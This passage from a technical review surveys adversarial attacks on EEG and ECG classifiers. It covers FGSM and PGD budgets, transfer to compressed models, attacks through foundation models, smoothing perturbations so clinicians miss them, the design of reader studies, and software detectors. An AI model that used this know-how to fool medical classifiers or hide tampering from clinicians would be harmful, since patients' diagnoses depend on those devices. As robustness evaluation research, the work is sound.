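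White noise at 20 dB has an RMS amplitude 10% of the channel's, nominally the same size as FGSM at 10%, but it lowered no detector's score by more than 0.02. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the noise passes through the detector's preprocessing. EEGNet's pipeline keeps 0.5–40 Hz of a recording that extends to 128 Hz, which removes about 69% of the white noise's power and leaves 56% of its amplitude. This filtering explains only a small part of the gap. At 5 dB, the noise left after filtering still has about 31% of the original channel's amplitude, yet it lowered EEGNet's score less than FGSM at 5% did.

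EventNet gives a cleaner comparison because it takes raw microvolts with no filtering or scaling, so the noise and the attack enter at the same point. FGSM at 10% lowered its score by 0.43, while white noise of ten times that amplitude lowered it by 0.14. FGSM's advantage was smaller on a second dataset, from Siena, where noise at 5 dB, with 5.6 times the amplitude, lowered the score as much as FGSM at 10%. EventNet's input has about 584,000 values, for which the linear formula allows a ratio of up to 764. Perturbations this large are probably well outside the range where the network is nearly linear, and one FGSM step doesn't find the worst perturbation.

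### Two EEGNet curves with different units

Rehman and Shafique's attack, described earlier, cut EEGNet's accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8% at ε = 0.005 standard deviations. They used PGD with 20 steps and five restarts, and the task was to classify four imagined movements in recordings from nine people. If every input misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the attack succeeded on about 60% of the inputs that EEGNet had classified correctly. ShallowConvNet had almost the same clean accuracy (57.7%) but kept 42.4% under attack, which gives a success rate of about 27% on the same assumption.

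Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, attacked EEGNet on the same dataset with 40 PGD steps and two restarts. The paper is mainly about a mathematical robustness certificate, but it also gives a full accuracy curve, starting from 59.4% on clean recordings. The last column below shows the perturbation size per sample if ε is an L2 limit and the perturbation is spread evenly over 22 channels and 4 seconds at 250 Hz. The 4-second window is an assumption.

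| ε | Accuracy under attack | Approximate success rate | RMS amplitude if ε is an L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 10% | 0.0003 SD |
| 0.10 | 48.5% | 18% | 0.0007 SD |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 43% | 0.0017 SD |
| 0.50 | 17.2% | 71% | 0.0034 SD |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | 95% | 0.0067 SD |

If both papers' ε values are L∞ budgets in standard deviations, their results are very hard to reconcile. Bindra's EEGNet lost 5.7 percentage points at ε = 0.05, while Rehman and Shafique's lost 34.6 points at ε = 0.005. By interpolation, Bindra's attack needs an ε of about 0.38, 77 times as large, to cause the same loss.

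Bindra doesn't state which norm PGD used, but L2 is much more likely. The random perturbations in the same audit have L2 limits, and the certificate uses spectral norms, which measure how far an input change of a given L2 size can move the output. Converting the budgets to L2 also removes most of the disagreement. Rehman and Shafique's ε of 0.005 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.79, about twice Bindra's 0.38. Bindra's smaller budget makes sense because an L2 attacker has an advantage at matched budgets.

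The paper's test with Gaussian noise suggests the same. EEGNet lost 16.2 points under noise of severity 0.25 and 30.9 under noise of severity 0.50, compared with 25.7 under PGD at ε = 0.25. If severity means standard deviations and the PGD budget were L∞, the computed perturbation would have had almost no advantage over random noise. If the budget was L2, noise with the same effect has a norm roughly 150 to 300 times the attack's, in line with a √n of about 148. Different scaling or a badly chosen step size could still explain part of the gap, and only the attack code would settle the question.

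The attacks also degrade decoders that aren't neural networks. Bindra attacked two older decoders that combine fixed spatial filters with a linear classifier. At ε = 0.25, one fell from 58.6% to 25.1% and the other from 61.7% to 37.3%.

### Attacks that carry over to compressed models

Developers often compress a network before putting it on a small device, so an evaluator may test a different version from the one patients use. Rehman and Shafique compared pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, with quantisation, which stores numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. At ε = 0.005, EEGNet's accuracy was 23.6% with half its weights removed and about 22.5% after quantisation, so neither method gave meaningful protection against a direct attack.

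They then computed perturbations on one version and used them against another. To express the result they used:

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

An efficiency of 1 means the transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one. Between the original and quantised EEGNet, efficiency was at least 0.994 in both directions. Pruning half of EEGNet's weights reduced it to 0.963 for attacks computed on the original network and 0.928 for attacks computed on the pruned one. On ShallowConvNet, pruning reduced it to about 0.90. The pruned networks' gradients pointed in slightly different directions from the originals', which probably explains the loss. An attacker who has the original network can still do at least about 90% as much damage to a compressed copy as a direct attack would.

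Transfer efficiency depends on the budget. At large budgets, both attacks reduce accuracy to its minimum, so the ratio approaches 1 even if the transferred attack is much weaker at small budgets.

Most of these tests simulated quantisation in software. When Rehman and Shafique ran the quantised EEGNet on an embedded computer, its predictions under attack matched those from the simulation in 97.8% of cases.

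### ECG results

Recent ECG studies test fewer attack strengths than the EEG ones. *CPR* (2025) reports that a smooth perturbation lowered the F1 score of a network trained on PTB-XL, a large public ECG collection, from 0.796 to 0.532. Because it reports only one attack strength, readers can't tell whether a slightly smaller perturbation would have done nearly as much damage or almost none. Jia and Liao varied the perturbation limit on the chest leads from 0.02 to 0.60 mV, and their attack passed 90% success at 0.2 mV.

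*Lightweight MobileNetV1+GRU for ECG Biometric Authentication* (2025), on networks that identify people by their heartbeat, shows that the robustness ranking of two networks can reverse as the perturbation grows. It describes the networks trained on three of its four datasets as highly robust to FGSM and the one trained on the fourth, CYBHi, as less robust. At ε = 0.0001, the MIT-BIH network had a far lower loss than the CYBHi network, 0.14 against 3.55. At ε = 0.1, the MIT-BIH network had the higher loss, and its accuracy was 0.87% compared with 17.57% for CYBHi. None of the four networks was robust at ε = 0.1, so "highly robust" can only apply to smaller perturbations.

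### Attacks through public foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that one group trains on a big collection of recordings and others adapt to their own tasks. *SW-ProxyCE* examines what an attacker can do to an adapted version with access to only the public model and 20 labelled recordings per class. The attack runs the labelled recordings through the public model and averages the outputs for each class. It then uses one FGSM step to push a new recording's output away from its own class average and towards the others.

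Across 36 combinations of model, task and test procedure, mean accuracy fell from 65.6% on clean recordings to 49.4% at ε = 0.05, 41.4% at 0.10 and 35.9% at 0.20. Attack success depended heavily on how the victim had adapted the public model. At ε = 0.10, the success rate was 60% when the victim had trained only a new final layer, but 28% when the victim had retrained the whole network, which moves it further from the public version.

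On imagined movements, increasing the attacker's labelled recordings from 20 to 100 per class also raised the average loss of balanced accuracy from 20 to 30 percentage points at the same ε. With labelled recordings from one person in a different dataset, made with different equipment, the average loss was still 17 points. A success curve for a transfer attack therefore holds only for the stated amount of attacker data. A white-box attack on the adapted models could be considerably stronger.

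For comparison, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added random noise to the inputs of EEG foundation models that they had fully retrained for each task. White noise at −5 dB, 1.8 times the signal's amplitude, lowered the most resistant model's balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the others' by 11.9 to 20.1. The transfer attack reduced the accuracy of fully retrained models by 14 points on average at ε = 0.10, or 20 dB, with about 300 times less power than the white noise. The tasks and most of the models differ, so this comparison only roughly indicates the gap between random noise and the attack.

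### How a curve can mislead

Weak attacks make a classifier look more robust than it is, especially at larger budgets. On handwritten digits, *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports accuracy of 97.7% under FGSM and 97.6% under PGD at ε = 0.02, but 84.6% and 75.1% at ε = 0.10. Rehman and Shafique saw the same pattern, with the gap between the two attacks growing from 0.06 points at ε = 0.001 to 0.93 points at ε = 0.01. FGSM may be enough for EEG budgets this small, but the seizure detectors were tested at budgets up to ten times larger. SeizureTransformer lost 0.56 of its F1 score at 5% and only 0.51 at 10%, although the attacker could have reused the 5% perturbation. The larger FGSM step evidently overshot, so the result understates the damage possible at 10%.

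A second curve, used in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, shows success against the number of attack steps at a fixed budget. It helps to show whether an attack is strong enough. In a pilot test by Rehman and Shafique, accuracy under PGD was 37.36% after 10, 20 and 50 steps, so more steps would probably not have lowered it further, though more restarts or a different attack might have.

Some networks resist gradient attacks only because their gradients are uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. EEGWaveNet, the least affected of the seizure detectors, takes a majority vote among five networks. A vote has no useful gradient, so Mohammadi and Zarei attacked the average of the five probabilities, and they caution that masking may still make EEGWaveNet look more robust than it is. A good check for masking is a transfer attack, which uses a perturbation computed on another network.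 If it causes more errors than a direct attack, the direct attack has missed a stronger perturbation. The quantised EEGNet passed this check, with 22.6% accuracy under direct attack and 22.8% under transfer.

Accuracy that rises under attack is a clearer warning. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, report that a network called DeepConvNet scored 47.66% on clean EEG but 99.44% under FGSM at ε = 0.1. They attribute the high scores in their tests to the choice of input, consistent training and averaging over several networks, but none of these explains why an attack should double a network's accuracy. The network may have been trained on FGSM examples. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to read the label from the perturbation. Whatever the cause, the figure is not evidence of robustness, and an evaluator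 who gets a similar result should first check the sign of the gradient step and then attack with PGD.

A poor classifier can also seem robust because its performance has little room to fall. After Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of EEGNet's weights, its accuracy was 26.0% on clean recordings and 24.0% under attack, while guessing among the four classes would give 25%. A classifier that gives every recording the same answer has an attack success rate of zero. EEGWaveNet's F1 score on the Siena recordings was only 0.08 before the attack, so it could not have fallen by more than 0.08. Reporting clean performance beside every drop makes such cases easy to spot.

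The range of budgets matters as much as their number. In *Evasion Attacks*, accuracy under PGD was 94% at ε = 0.05, 32% at 0.15 and 0.4% at 0.30, so a test that stopped at 0.05 would have missed the large drop that followed. A range that starts too high can also miss the steep part of the curve. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that white-box success against one family of medical-image classifiers stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% while ε rose 16-fold, and concluded that perturbation size and attack success are largely separate. A simpler explanation is that even the smallest budget was already past the steep part. *SW-ProxyCE* also started too high, though to a lesser degree, since more than half of the accuracy lost at ε = 0.20 was already lost at 0.05, its lowest budget. A pilot run with budgets spaced by factors of two or three can locate the steep part, where the evaluator can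 then add more points.

Finally, a success rate includes recordings that random noise would have caused the classifier to get wrong anyway. Across the 36 combinations in *SW-ProxyCE*, Gaussian noise changed an average of 7.6% of correct answers, against 43.7% for the attack at ε = 0.10. Some combinations were far from this average. For one foundation model that classified emotions in people it had not trained on, noise alone changed 43% of correct answers and the attack changed 71%. Without the noise result, a reader would attribute all 71% to the computed perturbation.

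## How the shape of a perturbation affects what human readers notice

Most evidence on how a perturbation's shape affects its visibility comes from ECG studies. They compare jagged perturbations, such as the square waves that ordinary PGD produces, with smooth ones, which vary slowly from sample to sample.

### Why ordinary PGD leaves steps in the trace

PGD perturbations resemble irregular square waves because the sign function in the PGD formula moves every sample by the same amount α at each step, however small its gradient. Han and colleagues ran PGD with ε = 10, α = 1 and 20 steps. A sample whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit of 10 after ten steps and stays there. Neighbouring samples often have gradients of the same sign, so they reach the same limit and form a plateau. Where the sign changes, the perturbation jumps by up to 20 from one sample to the next.

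If one unit is 1 µV, as the recordings' header files suggest, the largest jump is 20 µV, or 0.2 mm on standard ECG paper. A reader would miss it on the steep sides of a QRS complex but can notice it on the flat stretch between beats, where the heart produces no sudden changes.

The same change is easier to see in a plotted signal than in a photograph. Chen and colleagues took two sequences of numbers between −1 and 1, identical except for a few changes of 0.1, and drew them both as curves and as strips of grey. The differences were more prominent in the curves. *SWAP* (2023) similarly reports that FGSM leaves sharp, sawtooth-like peaks in a time series but less noticeable changes in an image.

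Removing the sign function makes perturbations less noticeable, but not enough to make the altered signals look real. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that a step proportional to the gradient has less low-frequency content than an FGSM step of the same L2 norm, and so produces fewer plateaus. But when Chen and colleagues minimised the L2 norm without using a sign function, their ECGs still had runs of small peaks that are almost impossible in a real heart rhythm.

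### Smoothing inside the attack

The simplest remedy would be to smooth a finished perturbation, but this can ruin the attack because averaging removes the fast changes it relied on. Han and colleagues instead put the smoothing inside the optimisation. They treat an unsmoothed sequence θ as the quantity to optimise, and add only its smoothed version to the recording:

x_adv(θ) = x + (1/5) · Σ (θ ∗ Kᵢ), for i = 1 to 5

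Here ∗ is convolution, the weighted averaging that does the smoothing. Each Kᵢ is a Gaussian kernel, a set of weights that follow a bell curve. The five kernels are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples wide, with standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 samples. PGD computes its gradient with respect to θ, so every step raises the classifier's loss on the smoothed trace. The search starts from an ordinary PGD perturbation and runs for 40 more steps, with θ clipped to ±10.

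Together, the five kernels act as one weighted average over 19 samples, or 63 milliseconds at 300 Hz. A jump from −10 to +10 in θ becomes a gradual rise over those 19 samples, and the largest change between neighbouring samples drops from 20 to about 3.3. The averaging leaves a 5 Hz wave with about 94% of its amplitude and a 50 Hz wave with 11%.

The smooth attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test ECGs it had classified correctly. Han and colleagues give no success rate for ordinary PGD at the same limit, so their results don't show how much the smoothing lowered the attack's success rate.

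The smooth perturbations still caused misclassification after the researchers altered them. Starting from one attacked ECG, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5, smoothed the perturbation again and clipped it. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every new version. The same procedure could produce adversarial examples for 87.6% of the attacked test recordings. The researchers also joined the left part of one attacked trace to the right part of another where the two crossed, and the network misclassified the joined traces too. Minor changes, such as rounding when a file is saved, are therefore unlikely to undo such an attack.

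### A measure of smoothness

Chen and colleagues measure smoothness by the variance of successive differences:

d_smooth(δ) = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁), for i = 2 to n

A lower score means a smoother perturbation. For a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency f, sampled at rate fs over whole cycles, the score is:

d_smooth = 2A² · sin²(πf / fs)

At 300 samples per second, a 50 Hz sine wave with an amplitude of 10 µV has a smoothness score of 2 × 100 × sin²(π/6) = 50 µV². A 1 Hz sine wave of the same amplitude has a score of 2 × 100 × sin²(π/300) ≈ 0.022 µV². The two waves have the same L∞ norm, L2 norm and SPR, but their smoothness scores differ by a factor of about 2,280.

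The table gives the scores of several perturbations at 300 samples per second, none of which changes any sample by more than 10 µV.

| Perturbation | Smoothness score (µV²) |
|---|---|
| Constant shift of 10 µV | 0 |
| Straight ramp from −10 to +10 µV | 0 |
| 1 Hz sine | 0.022 |
| 5 Hz sine | 0.55 |
| 5 Hz square wave | 13 |
| 50 Hz sine | 50 |
| ±10 µV with a random sign at every sample | 200 |
| Zigzag between +10 and −10 µV at every sample | 400 |

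The square wave scores about 24 times as high as the sine wave of the same frequency because it has sudden jumps of the kind that the smooth attack removes.

The smoothness score does not limit the size of a perturbation. A constant shift scores zero whether it is 10 µV or 10 mV. A straight ramp also scores zero because its successive differences are all equal, although Chen and colleagues describe zero as the case in which the perturbation is constant. A 1 Hz sine with an amplitude of 477 µV, nearly half the height of a typical QRS complex, has the same score as a 50 Hz sine of 10 µV. Chen and colleagues' attack keeps the mean and variance of the altered recording fixed, which rules out a plain shift, and one version adds 0.01 times the squared L2 norm to the score. An evaluator who reports smoothness should also give the L∞ norm or RMS amplitude.

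The score also depends on the sampling rate. Doubling the rate to 600 Hz reduces the score of the same 1 Hz sine to a quarter. Dividing the score by the perturbation's variance removes the dependence on amplitude but not on sampling rate, so a report needs to state the rate with either version of the score.

Chen and colleagues first considered dynamic time warping, a distance measure that aligns two curves by stretching and compressing them in time before comparing their values. They cite perception studies in which its rankings of curves were closer to people's than those of ordinary distance measures. But a version suitable for gradient attacks took 12.28 seconds of processor time per step, compared with 0.05 seconds for the variance of differences.

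Another approach is to penalise the absolute differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation. *SWAP* describes an earlier attack of this type, the smoothed gradient method. An absolute penalty is the same for one jump of 20 µV as for twenty steps of 1 µV in the same direction, so it doesn't favour gradual changes over the abrupt jumps of a square wave. A squared penalty is 20 times larger for the jump than for the twenty steps.

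For images, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds no established smoothness measure for adversarial perturbations and proposes two. One measures how much a perturbation changes when it is smoothed at several strengths, since a smooth signal changes little. This would also work for an ECG, and setting the smoothing widths in milliseconds would make results at different sampling rates easier to compare.

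### What a constraint on shape costs the attacker

The linear classifier from earlier sections shows why a restricted shape usually needs a larger perturbation. Without restrictions, an L2 budget of ε can move the score by ε times the L2 norm of the weights w. If the attacker may use only some frequencies, or only some samples, then only the part of w within that allowed set counts. Call it w_S:

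largest shift = ε · (L2 norm of w_S)

required increase in L2 norm = (L2 norm of w) / (L2 norm of w_S)

For example, if a quarter of the weights' total power lies below 15 Hz, an attack confined to those frequencies needs twice the L2 norm of an unrestricted attack. If all the weights are equal and the attacker may change only 5% of the samples, the L2 norm must be 4.5 times as large and each changed sample must move 20 times as far. If the weights differ, an attacker who can choose the samples with the largest weights needs smaller increases.

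*SmoothFool* (2019) found that, as expected, smoother perturbations of photographs needed larger magnitudes. Success also varied by class. Very smooth perturbations fooled one network on more than half of its bird images but had almost no effect on cars. An ECG test should therefore report the success of smooth attacks separately for each diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues found that requiring perturbations to be smooth did not make attacks fail more often. Of the 3,900 targeted attacks they made with each measure, 31 failed with the L2 norm, one with the smoothness score and none with the two combined. But they set no fixed limit on perturbation size and don't report the sizes, so the smooth perturbations may have been larger.

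Gu and colleagues took the opposite approach and filtered out the lowest quarter of the perturbation's frequency range. Their attack also concentrates the change on the stretch of signal that best separates the classes and scales the rest down to a tenth. The table compares it with PGD and the smoothed gradient method on three ECG classifiers. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the L2 norm.

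| Classifier | PGD | Smoothed gradient | Local, high-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 84.6%, 13.3 | 80.4%, 14.3 | 83.5%, 10.3 |
| InceptionTime | 84.1%, 14.8 | 82.1%, 15.8 | 82.6%, 13.3 |
| MiniRocket | 80.4%, 17.3 | 82.5%, 17.1 | 84.6%, 14.2 |

The smoothed gradient method scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower than PGD on two classifiers and 2 points higher on the third. The local, high-frequency attack stayed within 2 points of PGD or beat it, with an L2 norm 10–22% smaller. The stated L2 budget was 0.25, so norms above 10 must be on some other scale, and only the ratios between them are informative.

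Gu and colleagues also ran their attack on InceptionTime without the frequency filter. The success rate was 82.5% without the filter and 82.6% with it, so removing the slow frequencies did not reduce success. However, ordinary preprocessing could remove the perturbation that remains. The filter's cutoff is an eighth of the sampling rate, which would be 37.5 Hz for an ECG sampled at 300 Hz, so a 40 Hz low-pass filter applied after the point of attack would remove nearly all of the perturbation.

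The two groups of researchers disagree about which part of a square wave people notice. Gu and colleagues think it is the plateaus, so they keep fast oscillations. Han and colleagues use smoothing that keeps slow changes and removes the sharp edges. A regular square wave contains both, with 81% of its power at its fundamental frequency and the rest at the higher frequencies that form the edges. Gu and colleagues report no test with human readers. The lay viewers described below preferred smooth perturbations, but the comparison was with jagged ones spread over the trace, not local ones.

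Restricting a perturbation to a few samples or channels doesn't always make an attack less successful. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, a search that changed only some electrodes and time slices reached a success rate of 0.80, against 0.59 for the best attack that changed the whole map, under the same distortion limit. The sparse search probably did better because it works directly on the values for each electrode, not because it is sparse. The whole-map attack loses part of its effect when the software converts the map back into those values. The sparse search also spreads any distortion over the limit to the other electrodes, so the final perturbation is less sparse than the name suggests.

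*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* used latent-space perturbations, which are made in a compressed representation and decoded into waveforms, as training examples, and this training helped. For patients with pacemakers, the AUC for detecting a weakly pumping heart was 0.73 with latent-space perturbations and 0.68 with perturbations added directly to the ECG. The paper includes neither an attack success rate nor a reader test.

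Anyone who attacks a classifier with latent perturbations should also test it on recordings that were encoded and decoded without a perturbation. The decoder doesn't reproduce an ECG perfectly, so reconstruction alone may cause some of the classifier's errors.

### Three questions for a human reader

Researchers can ask readers whether the diagnosis is unchanged, which of two altered traces looks closer to the original, or which of two traces was altered. The main evidence on all three questions still comes from two ECG studies, one from 2019 and one from 2020. The table's results from two clinicians are from Han and colleagues, and the rest are from Chen and colleagues.

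| Question | Readers | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these two traces show the same class? | 2 clinicians | 250 pairs, original and smooth attack | Yes for 246.5 pairs on average |
| What is the diagnosis? | 3 cardiologists | 12 originals and 36 altered versions, shuffled | Unchanged for every altered version |
| Which altered trace is closer to the original? | 57 lay viewers | 600 comparisons, 5 votes each | Smooth version won 81% |
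| Which trace is altered? | 2 clinicians | 100 pairs, ordinary PGD | 95% correct |
| Which trace is altered? | 2 clinicians | 100 pairs, smooth attack | 62% correct |

The two clinicians thought the smooth attack had changed the diagnosis in 1.4% of pairs. If those pairs are representative, excluding such cases lowers the 74% success rate to about 73%. But the clinicians saw both traces together, which encourages readers to judge nearly identical traces the same. Having them read each trace separately, days apart, would be a harder test.

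The three cardiologists diagnosed each trace on its own. None changed a diagnosis, but there were only 12 original recordings. Even if the 36 altered traces are independent, the result is compatible with a true change rate of up to 8%. For the 12 traces made with the smoothness score alone, the limit is 22%.

This test can't show whether smoothness helps, because the jagged L2 attack also left every diagnosis unchanged. The diagnoses probably stayed the same because the cardiologists judged rhythm by the intervals between peaks, while most of the perturbation fell in the valleys. The cardiologists noticed the changes but thought instrument noise might have caused them. Readers can therefore notice a perturbation without suspecting an attack, and their diagnoses alone don't show whether they noticed or suspected anything.

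The 81% from lay viewers is the share of comparisons in which at least three of five viewers chose the smooth version over the L2 version. The published vote counts imply that the smooth version's share of individual votes was lower, between 64% and 78%. In another comparison, the pure smoothness score beat the mixture of smoothness and L2 norm in 60% of cases. These results rank attacks by appearance, but they don't show whether viewers would have taken any of the traces for an unaltered ECG.

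### How visible were the smooth attacks?

Percentages correct are hard to compare between test designs because the chance level and the difficulty vary. Researchers who study perception often convert them to d′, the distance between a reader's average impressions of clean and altered traces, in standard deviations. A value of zero means that the reader can't tell them apart. When the reader sees one clean and one altered trace and must pick the altered one:

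d′ = √2 · z(p)

Here p is the proportion correct and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For ordinary PGD, z(0.95) = 1.645, so d′ ≈ 2.3. For the smooth attack, z(0.62) = 0.305, so d′ ≈ 0.43. The conversion assumes that each pair contained exactly one altered trace and that readers did not favor either position. In such a test, the proportion correct also equals the detection AUC, so a clinician's 62% can be compared directly with a program's AUC of 0.62.

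Han and colleagues call the smooth examples indistinguishable from the originals, but the clinicians' average score of 62% is probably better than chance. The heart-rhythm specialist scored 65 out of 100 (two-sided p = 0.004 against guessing) and the other clinician scored 59 (p = 0.09). The average of 62 correct on 100 pairs has a p-value of about 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 71%, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.08 to 0.78. Pooling the answers as 124 correct out of 200 would give a much smaller p-value, but the two clinicians' answers are not independent if they judged the same pairs.

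The drop from 95% to 62% may not be due to shape alone, because smoothing also makes the perturbation smaller. The five kernels reduce the RMS amplitude from 10 to about 3 if the values of θ switch between +10 and −10 at random, but leave it close to 10 if θ keeps the same sign for long stretches. The actual amplitude must lie between these two values, but the researchers don't report it. A test of shape alone would scale both kinds of perturbation to the same RMS amplitude.

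The order of the tests may also have affected the results, because the clinicians judged the ordinary attacks before the smooth ones. They may have kept looking for square waves that were no longer there, or they may have improved with practice.

In practice a clinician has no clean copy for comparison, which makes detection harder. The usual model assumes that readers' impressions of clean and attacked traces are normally distributed with equal spread. Under that model, a reader who wrongly flags 5% of clean traces would catch about 75% of attacks at a d′ of 2.3 and 11% at a d′ of 0.43.

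The reader figures above come from the 2019 preprint of a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. A news report on the published version, Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), also gives the 1.4% figure. The 95% and 62% are best attributed to the preprint unless they have been checked against the journal article.

There is little newer evidence. Jia and Liao say that cardiologists found their ECG perturbations plausible, but do not report the number of readers, the study design or the scores. The closest recent test, in *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, used generated ECGs rather than adversarially perturbed ones. Three cardiologists viewed a shuffled, balanced set of 50 real and generated traces, one at a time, and correctly classified 52%, 44% and 44% of them.

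The blinding and balance are good, but 50 traces are too few to show that readers can't tell the difference. A reader with a d′ of 0.43, judging one trace at a time, would be right about 59% of the time and would score significantly above chance in fewer than one in five tests of this length.

### Claims about EEG rest on plots

Published tests of whether EEG readers notice adversarial perturbations are hard to find, if any exist. Most claims that the changes are invisible rest on plots of the clean and attacked signals. Mohammadi and Zarei show clean and attacked traces that overlap almost exactly after an FGSM attack at ε = 0.05 on the EEGNet seizure detector. In their examples, the attack raised the detector's seizure probability for a background window from 0.05 to 0.89 and lowered it for a seizure window from 0.90 to 0.12. *Perturbing BEAMs* also shows original and attacked EEG overlapping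 almost completely.

*Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) attacked a speller whose characters flicker at different rates, so that the user's EEG follows the rate of the character they are watching. The paper says that human eyes can barely see the perturbation, and average frequency spectra of the clean and attacked recordings showed no noticeable difference. But a plot of the perturbation at ten times its size shows a regular rhythm. For one user whose EEG followed an 8 Hz flicker, the perturbation added a rhythm at 13 Hz, the rate of the attacker's chosen character.

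A plot that overlays the original and perturbed signals is weak evidence that a reader would miss the perturbation, because the printed line hides any change thinner than itself. On a channel with a standard deviation of 20 µV, ε = 0.05 changes each sample by 1 µV, which is 0.14 mm at a common clinical display setting of 7 µV per millimetre. A change this small may well be invisible at that setting, but a reader who enlarges the trace might see it. EEG readers also compare many channels at once, so a faint rhythm that appears on all of them could be easier to notice than a plot of one channel suggests.

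### Designing a reader study

A sound study collects diagnoses before the readers know that some traces are altered. Each reader diagnoses one trace at a time, in random order, and sees the clean and altered versions of a recording in separate sessions, ideally weeks apart. Some clean recordings should appear twice, because clinicians don't always agree with their own earlier readings, and the repeats show how often a diagnosis changes without an attack. If readers change 3% of diagnoses on repeated clean traces and 4% on attacked ones, the attack accounts for about one percentage point.

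The detection test comes afterwards, and can show readers either pairs of traces or single traces. Pairs are efficient for comparing attack methods, but single traces are closer to clinical work. Besides clean and attacked traces, the set should include recordings with added random noise of the same RMS amplitude and frequency content as the attack. Otherwise a reader can score well by rejecting every noisy trace. It helps to ask readers whether anything in each trace looks unusual, and whether the cause looks like interference or tampering. The cardiologists who blamed instrument noise would have answered yes to the first question without suspecting tampering.

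Testing several perturbation sizes lets the evaluator estimate, for each type of perturbation, the amplitude at which d′ reaches 1, where readers pick the perturbed recording from a pair about 76% of the time. One attack might reach that level at 8 µV and another at 25 µV, a difference that can't be estimated from a single test at 10 µV. The recordings should be a random sample of successful attacks within each diagnosis, because hand-picked examples tend to have the least visible perturbations.

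Studies should report display settings as carefully as the perturbation budget. ECG studies should state the paper speed (usually 25 mm per second), the voltage scale (usually 10 mm per mV), any display filter and whether readers could zoom in. At 25 mm per second, each millimetre of an ECG sampled 300 times per second contains 12 samples. A perturbation that zigzags from sample to sample would then look like a slightly thicker line, but it would be obvious when enlarged. EEG studies should state the sensitivity in µV per millimetre, the seconds per page and the montage, meaning which electrodes the display subtracts from which.

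Showing that readers can't see an attack takes far more trials than showing that they can. A study needs about 135 independent trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 62% on pairs, and about 860 to show that the true score is within 5 percentage points of guessing. Several readers can share the trials, but answers from the same reader, or about the same recording, tend to be similar. Studies should therefore resample both readers and recordings to compute confidence intervals, and should report every reader's score. Results from only two or three readers are weak evidence about clinicians in general, however many traces each reader sees.

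Readers' experience with attacks also matters. Readers who have never seen an attack represent ordinary practice fairly well, but someone who audits recordings for fraud would learn what to look for. A study can cover both cases by testing readers before and after showing them labelled examples of each attack, with new recordings in the second test.

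## How well software detects adversarial perturbations

Software can check every recording, including the many that no clinician reads, and it can examine the classifier's internal activity as well as the trace. Most detectors give each recording a score. Their quality is usually measured by the detection AUC, the chance that a random attacked recording scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation.

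### Four kinds of check

Signal-quality and spectral tests use only the recording. A signal-quality test rejects recordings with gross faults, such as extreme amplitudes or heavy noise, which are fairly easy to detect. In *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025), nearly all the small anomaly detectors reached AUCs close to 1.0 on ECGs too noisy to analyse, but AUCs mostly stayed below 0.70 for heart attacks or changes in the ST segment and T wave. These ECGs contained diagnoses unfamiliar to the detectors, not adversarial perturbations. However, cardiologists usually look for an ST shift of about 100 µV before they suspect a heart attack, so a filter that misses such changes may well miss a 10 µV perturbation too.

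A spectral test checks whether the recording's power is spread over frequencies in the normal way. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) combines two such tests for time series. One uses a Fourier transform, which describes the whole recording and suits steady distortions, and the other uses a wavelet transform, which describes short stretches and suits brief, fast distortions. The method keeps the higher of the two scores to avoid missing a perturbation that only one test detects. This also raises the false-positive rate. If each test wrongly flags 1% of clean recordings and the errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags about 2%.

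The other three checks use the classifier itself. Chen and Wu (2022) took them from image recognition and applied them to EEG in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

Dropout uncertainty measures how much the classifier's answer changes when random parts of the network are switched off. Developers normally use dropout only in training. Here the software leaves it on, runs the same recording T times and computes the total variance of the class probabilities:

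uncertainty = (1/T) Σ sₜ·sₜ − s̄·s̄

The list sₜ holds the class probabilities from pass t, and s̄ is the average of these lists. If every pass gives the same probabilities, the uncertainty is zero. If a two-class network outputs 90% and 10% in half the passes and 10% and 90% in the rest, the uncertainty is 0.32.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how other recordings surround this one in the network's features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer:

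LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ)], for i = 1 to k

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour in a batch of recordings. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours in two dimensions and about eight times as many in three. The formula uses this relationship to estimate the dimension from the distances. The test assumes that an attack raises a recording's LID by pushing it slightly off the region where real recordings lie.

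Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features f lie from the centre of the nearest class:

distance² = min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The centre μ_c is the average of the features over the training recordings of class c, and the covariance matrix C describes how features vary together within a class. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training recordings vary little.

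### Three attacks on two EEG datasets

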